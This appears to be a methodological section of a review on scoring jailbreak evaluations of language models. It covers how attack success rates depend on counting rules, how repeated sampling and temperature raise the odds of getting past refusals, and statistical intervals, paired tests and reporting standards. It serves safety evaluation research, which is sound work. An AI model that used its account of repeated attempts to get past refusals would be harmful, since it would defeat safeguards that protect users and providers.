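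## Counting attempts, estimating uncertainty and reporting results

After a judge has ruled on every response, the tester combines the verdicts into an attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues point out that ASR usually measures the share of goals the attacker achieves, with each goal being one harmful request, rather than the share of attacks that succeed, as its name implies. If the attacker may try several times per request, the ASR depends on how the tester counts those tries.

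Suppose a tester tries three jailbreaks on each of ten requests. Jailbreak A works on requests 1 to 4, B on 3 to 6, and C on 7 and 8.

| Counting rule | Successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 10 of 30 | 33% |
| The best single jailbreak | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Requests on which at least one jailbreak works | 8 of 10 | 80% |

A paper could report any of these as its ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper used the label "Top-1" for the second rule and another used it for the third, so the label alone does not identify the rule.

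### How extra attempts raise the rate

Let p be the probability that a single attempt at a request succeeds. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so if attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a model refuses a request 99 times in 100, and attempts are independent, the probability that it complies at least once in a test that allows 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98.

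A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers collected eight responses to each request under each of 49 decoding settings, which control how the model picks its words, and used a scoring model to choose the best of the 392. For GCG, they collected one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the two rates can't be used to judge which attack is more effective. They suggest giving GCG 392 attempts as well, using the candidate prompts it produces during its search.

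They also repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment with 49 responses per request under each setting. The share of single responses that succeeded stayed near 20% in most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. This can happen because the second share also depends on how successes are spread across requests. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the others never do, 20% of requests have at least one success after 49 attempts, but if every request succeeds 20% of the time, almost 100% do.

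An attack tested with many attempts should have to beat the baseline of sending the unaltered request the same number of times. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this baseline on Llama 2 7B Chat with Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts. With 50 responses per prompt at a temperature of 2.0, the attack success rate was 0.83. In Chu and colleagues' own study, which allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 0.88 ± 0.04 on this model, and most were below 0.6.

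The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough. The 0.83 also probably overstates how often the model gave harmful help. Some of the 160 prompts are harmless, and a judge's false positives accumulate over repeated attempts, as Beyer and colleagues warn. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, 50 failed attempts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false success. These faults matter less if the baseline and the jailbreak use the same prompts, judge and number of attempts, because the faults then inflate both results.

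The right number of attempts depends on the purpose. An attacker may need little computing time to send hundreds of prompts, but a provider could notice so many similar queries. An attack that uses more computing time to find one reliable prompt would be harder to spot. Beyer and colleagues recommend clearly separating results for the two kinds of attack.

### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only a sample of the requests people might send, and another sample would give a somewhat different ASR. For n independent requests, the standard error is approximately:

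standard error = √(ASR × (1 − ASR) / n)

In Beyer and colleagues' example, attacks succeed on 75 of 150 requests, or 50%. The standard error is 4.1 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Two such tests of the same system could easily differ by several percentage points.

The approximation fails when a defence blocks every request, because it gives a standard error of zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval, the exact method that Beyer and colleagues use, handles this case better. With no successes in 100 requests, its upper limit is 3.6%.

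Many researchers publish no measure of uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Published intervals can also be too narrow, because the formula assumes that items are independent. Robustness tests often break this assumption by including several altered versions of each base prompt. Suppose a tester makes 20 versions of each of 50 prompts. If the score is near 50%, the formula gives a standard error of 1.6 points for the 1,000 items. But if the model gets either all 20 versions of a prompt right or all 20 wrong, the test has only 50 independent observations, and the standard error is 7.1 points.

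Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation between related items. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. Another method is to draw many random samples of base prompts, keeping all versions of each prompt together, and measure how much the score varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method and cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

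### Sample size and paired comparisons

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size that really exists. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, calculates the sample size from a standard approximation. For true rates p₁ and p₂, a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of requests needed per system is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

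For rates of 45% and 55%, this gives about 390 requests per system. With 100, the power is about 29%, so the test would miss a real 10-point difference about seven times in ten. Detecting a 5-point difference near 50% takes nearly 1,600 requests per system.

These figures assume that each system faces a separate sample of requests. If both systems face the same requests, the tester can compare them request by request, and differences in difficulty partly cancel out. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as:

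√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here SE_A and SE_B are the two systems' standard errors, and r is the correlation between their results on individual requests. If r = 0.5, the number of requests needed to detect the 10-point difference falls from about 390 to 195. If the systems fail on unrelated requests, r is close to zero and pairing barely reduces that number.

A correlation near 0.5 seems to be common. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing roughly halves the variance on many benchmarks. Its examples are mainly coding and mathematics tests, so researchers should check whether the same holds for refusal tests.

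A paired test requires each model's result on every prompt, which published totals don't provide. Beyer and colleagues had only estimated totals for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on XSTest, 232 and 222 correct out of 250. Their unpaired test gave a p-value of 0.12, meaning that two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 12% of the time. If Claude also got all 18 of o1's errors wrong, the models would differ on only ten prompts, all in o1's favour, and a paired test would give a p-value of 0.002. If none of their errors overlapped, the p-value would be above 0.1. The totals alone therefore don't show whether a paired test would find a significant difference.

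Many robustness studies use far fewer than 195 requests. With 40 prompts and a rate near 50%, the 95% interval extends about 16 percentage points in each direction. Researchers often test a subset to save money, but Beyer and colleagues point out that this shifts the cost to later researchers, who have to rerun older methods on the new subset. They recommend small development sets for trying out ideas, while a paper's main claims would still require the full benchmark. They acknowledge that this could backfire if reviewers begin to accept results from the small sets.

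### Variation between prompts and between responses

Even with the prompts fixed, a score can vary because the model may respond differently each time. Miller separates this from variation between prompts. For n prompts with K responses to each, averaged within each prompt, the variance of the mean score is:

(V_prompts + V_responses / K) / n

V_prompts is the variance in success probability across prompts, and V_responses is the average variance among responses to the same prompt. Averaging K responses to each prompt makes the estimate more precise without changing what it measures, unlike counting a request as a success if any of K attempts works.

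In Miller's example, the prompts' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V_prompts is 1/12 and V_responses is 1/6. If a tester can collect 600 responses, one response to each of 600 prompts gives a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, while six responses to each of 100 prompts give 3.3. Adding prompts therefore reduces the standard error more than repeating them, if valid new prompts are available. If the tester has only 100 prompts, six responses to each are still better than one, which would give a standard error of 5.0 points.

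Averaging repeated responses to each prompt reduces uncertainty more in paired comparisons, because pairing removes much of the variation between prompts but not the randomness of the responses. For HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models must differ by about 11 points to reach statistical significance without pairing and 8 points with it. Combining pairing with averaging lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

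Many testers avoid random variation in responses by using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Beyer and colleagues say this is the most common choice in robustness research, but it can make a model look safer than it is. A model might refuse a request under greedy decoding but comply 30% of the time at the temperature used in deployment, and the test would record only the refusal. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can change the average score and make results vary more between prompts.

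Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, an extended version of a 2025 workshop paper, use repeated responses to estimate a separate refusal probability for each prompt. They begin with a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each probability from 0 to 1 is. After r refusals in n responses, the updated distribution is:

Beta(α + r, β + n − r)

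The starting values α and β represent what the tester assumes before seeing any responses. With α = β = 1, every refusal rate is equally plausible at first. Ten refusals in ten responses then leave only a 43% chance that the model refuses the prompt more than 95% of the time. If the model complies once in the ten responses, the chance is about 10%.

The method combines these distributions to estimate how many prompts the model refuses more often than a chosen threshold, such as 95%. It then picks the prompt whose next response should most reduce the uncertainty in that number, sends that prompt, and updates the estimate. The tester can stop when the estimate is precise enough.

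On two benchmarks for AI agents, this method needed 43% to 44% fewer responses than sending every prompt equally often. On MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, it needed less than half as many. On the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, it saved no responses with a threshold of 95%, because GPT-4o mini refused most of the prompts nearly every time and confirming such a high rate takes many responses per prompt. With thresholds of 80% or lower, it needed 54% to 84% fewer responses.

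An average can also hide prompts that the model rarely refuses. In the JailbreakBench test, Kher and colleagues estimate a 90% probability that there was at least one harmful prompt that the model refused less than 2% of the time. Their uncertainty estimates cover only repeated responses to a fixed set of prompts, so they don't show how the model would handle new prompts.

### Testing many models or attacks

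Testing many systems produces more false positives. If a tester compares 20 useless defences with an undefended model at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the comparisons are independent.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) examines the problem of multiple comparisons with six open models that answered the same 1,497 questions. Six models make 15 pairs. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so each pair would need a p-value below 0.0033. In Beyer and colleagues' analysis, the gap between o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet under an automatic judge had a p-value of about 0.004, which is significant on its own but would not be as one of 15 comparisons.

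Stricter thresholds make real differences harder to detect, which is a good reason to use pairing as well. Mandujano Reyes concludes that claims about rankings need both. Testers should also choose their best attack on one set of requests and measure its ASR on another, since the highest of many noisy rates is usually higher than that attack's true rate.

### How common reporting problems are

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that eight leading conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers independently assessed each paper for nine pitfalls, then discussed their differences. The last column adds papers in which a pitfall was partly or probably present.

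| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Present | Present, partly or probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | The paper does not identify the exact model | 53 (74%) | 62 (86%) |
| Data leakage | The training data may contain test data | 15 (21%) | 47 (65%) |
| Surrogate fallacy | The paper applies its findings to models it did not test | 14 (19%) | 34 (47%) |
| Context truncation | Inputs are too long for the model | 14 (19%) | 24 (33%) |
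| Prompt sensitivity | All models get one fixed prompt, or the prompt is too vague | 13 (18%) | 23 (32%) |
| Model collapse | Researchers train a model on other models' output | 10 (14%) | at least 10 |
| Label inaccuracy | Nobody checks labels that a model produced | 8 (11%) | 15 (21%) |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on features unrelated to the task | 4 (6%) | 22 (31%) |
| Data poisoning | Researchers train on web data without checking it | 3 (4%) | 20 (28%) |

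(For label inaccuracy, the paper gives both 8 papers and 15.3%, which do not match. The count of 8 fits its other figures.)

Every paper had at least one pitfall, and authors discussed only 15.7% of the cases. None discussed the most common pitfall, model ambiguity, which can have large effects. When Evertz and colleagues repeated a hate-speech test with two versions of GPT-4, one detected 82% of the hateful tweets and the other 41%.

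These rates describe security research in general, because only 38 of the 72 papers study the security or safety of language models themselves. The others use models for tasks such as finding software bugs. Reviewers inferred much of the leakage, marking it as probable if a test set was public before the model's training-data cutoff. The list does not cover sampling error or the number of attempts, so the survey does not measure how often those problems occur.

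### What to report

Readers can often correct for a questionable choice if they know what the testers did. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and leave its calculation out of their published code. They had to run new experiments for their own study because existing records were not detailed enough. A useful report would include the following:

| Entry | What to publish | Reason |
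|---|---|---|
| Model version | The dated release or exact file, and the number of bits per weight | Developers update models without changing their names |
| Template | One complete input, including the system message | Small differences in format can change the ASR |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, other sampling settings and maximum response length | A higher temperature can raise the ASR when many attempts count |
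| Item list | Every prompt used and every prompt excluded | Others can test the same items and make paired comparisons |
| Attempts | The maximum per request and the rule for stopping | A 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% over 392 attempts |
| Selection rule | Which responses count, and who or what chose them | The same 30 attempts can give an ASR of 33%, 40% or 80% |
| Judge error | True-positive and false-positive rates for each system | Readers need both to correct the ASR |
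| Interval | A 95% interval for each rate and difference, clustered by base prompt | Readers can see which differences chance could explain |
| Raw outputs | Every response and verdict, with restricted access to dangerous ones | Others can apply a different judge or counting rule |

Most entries require little more than careful record-keeping, but measuring judge error takes human labour, and a narrow interval takes many requests. Beyer and colleagues concede that larger samples can be too expensive for academic groups. With its default settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes, or runs of the model, for each request, so a test with 390 requests would take about 100 million passes for each system.

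They also concede that small samples let researchers try ideas quickly and are enough when an effect is large. If an attack succeeds on all 50 requests, the exact 95% interval runs from 93% to 100%, so a larger sample would add little. They cite evidence that 100 well-chosen questions can estimate a model's score on all of MMLU. This evidence gives less support to small refusal tests, because knowing which questions predict knowledge scores may not help much in choosing harmful requests. A group that can run only 50 requests per system can still publish useful results, but it should report that an unpaired test of that size has 80% power only for differences of about 27 percentage points or more when rates are near 50%.
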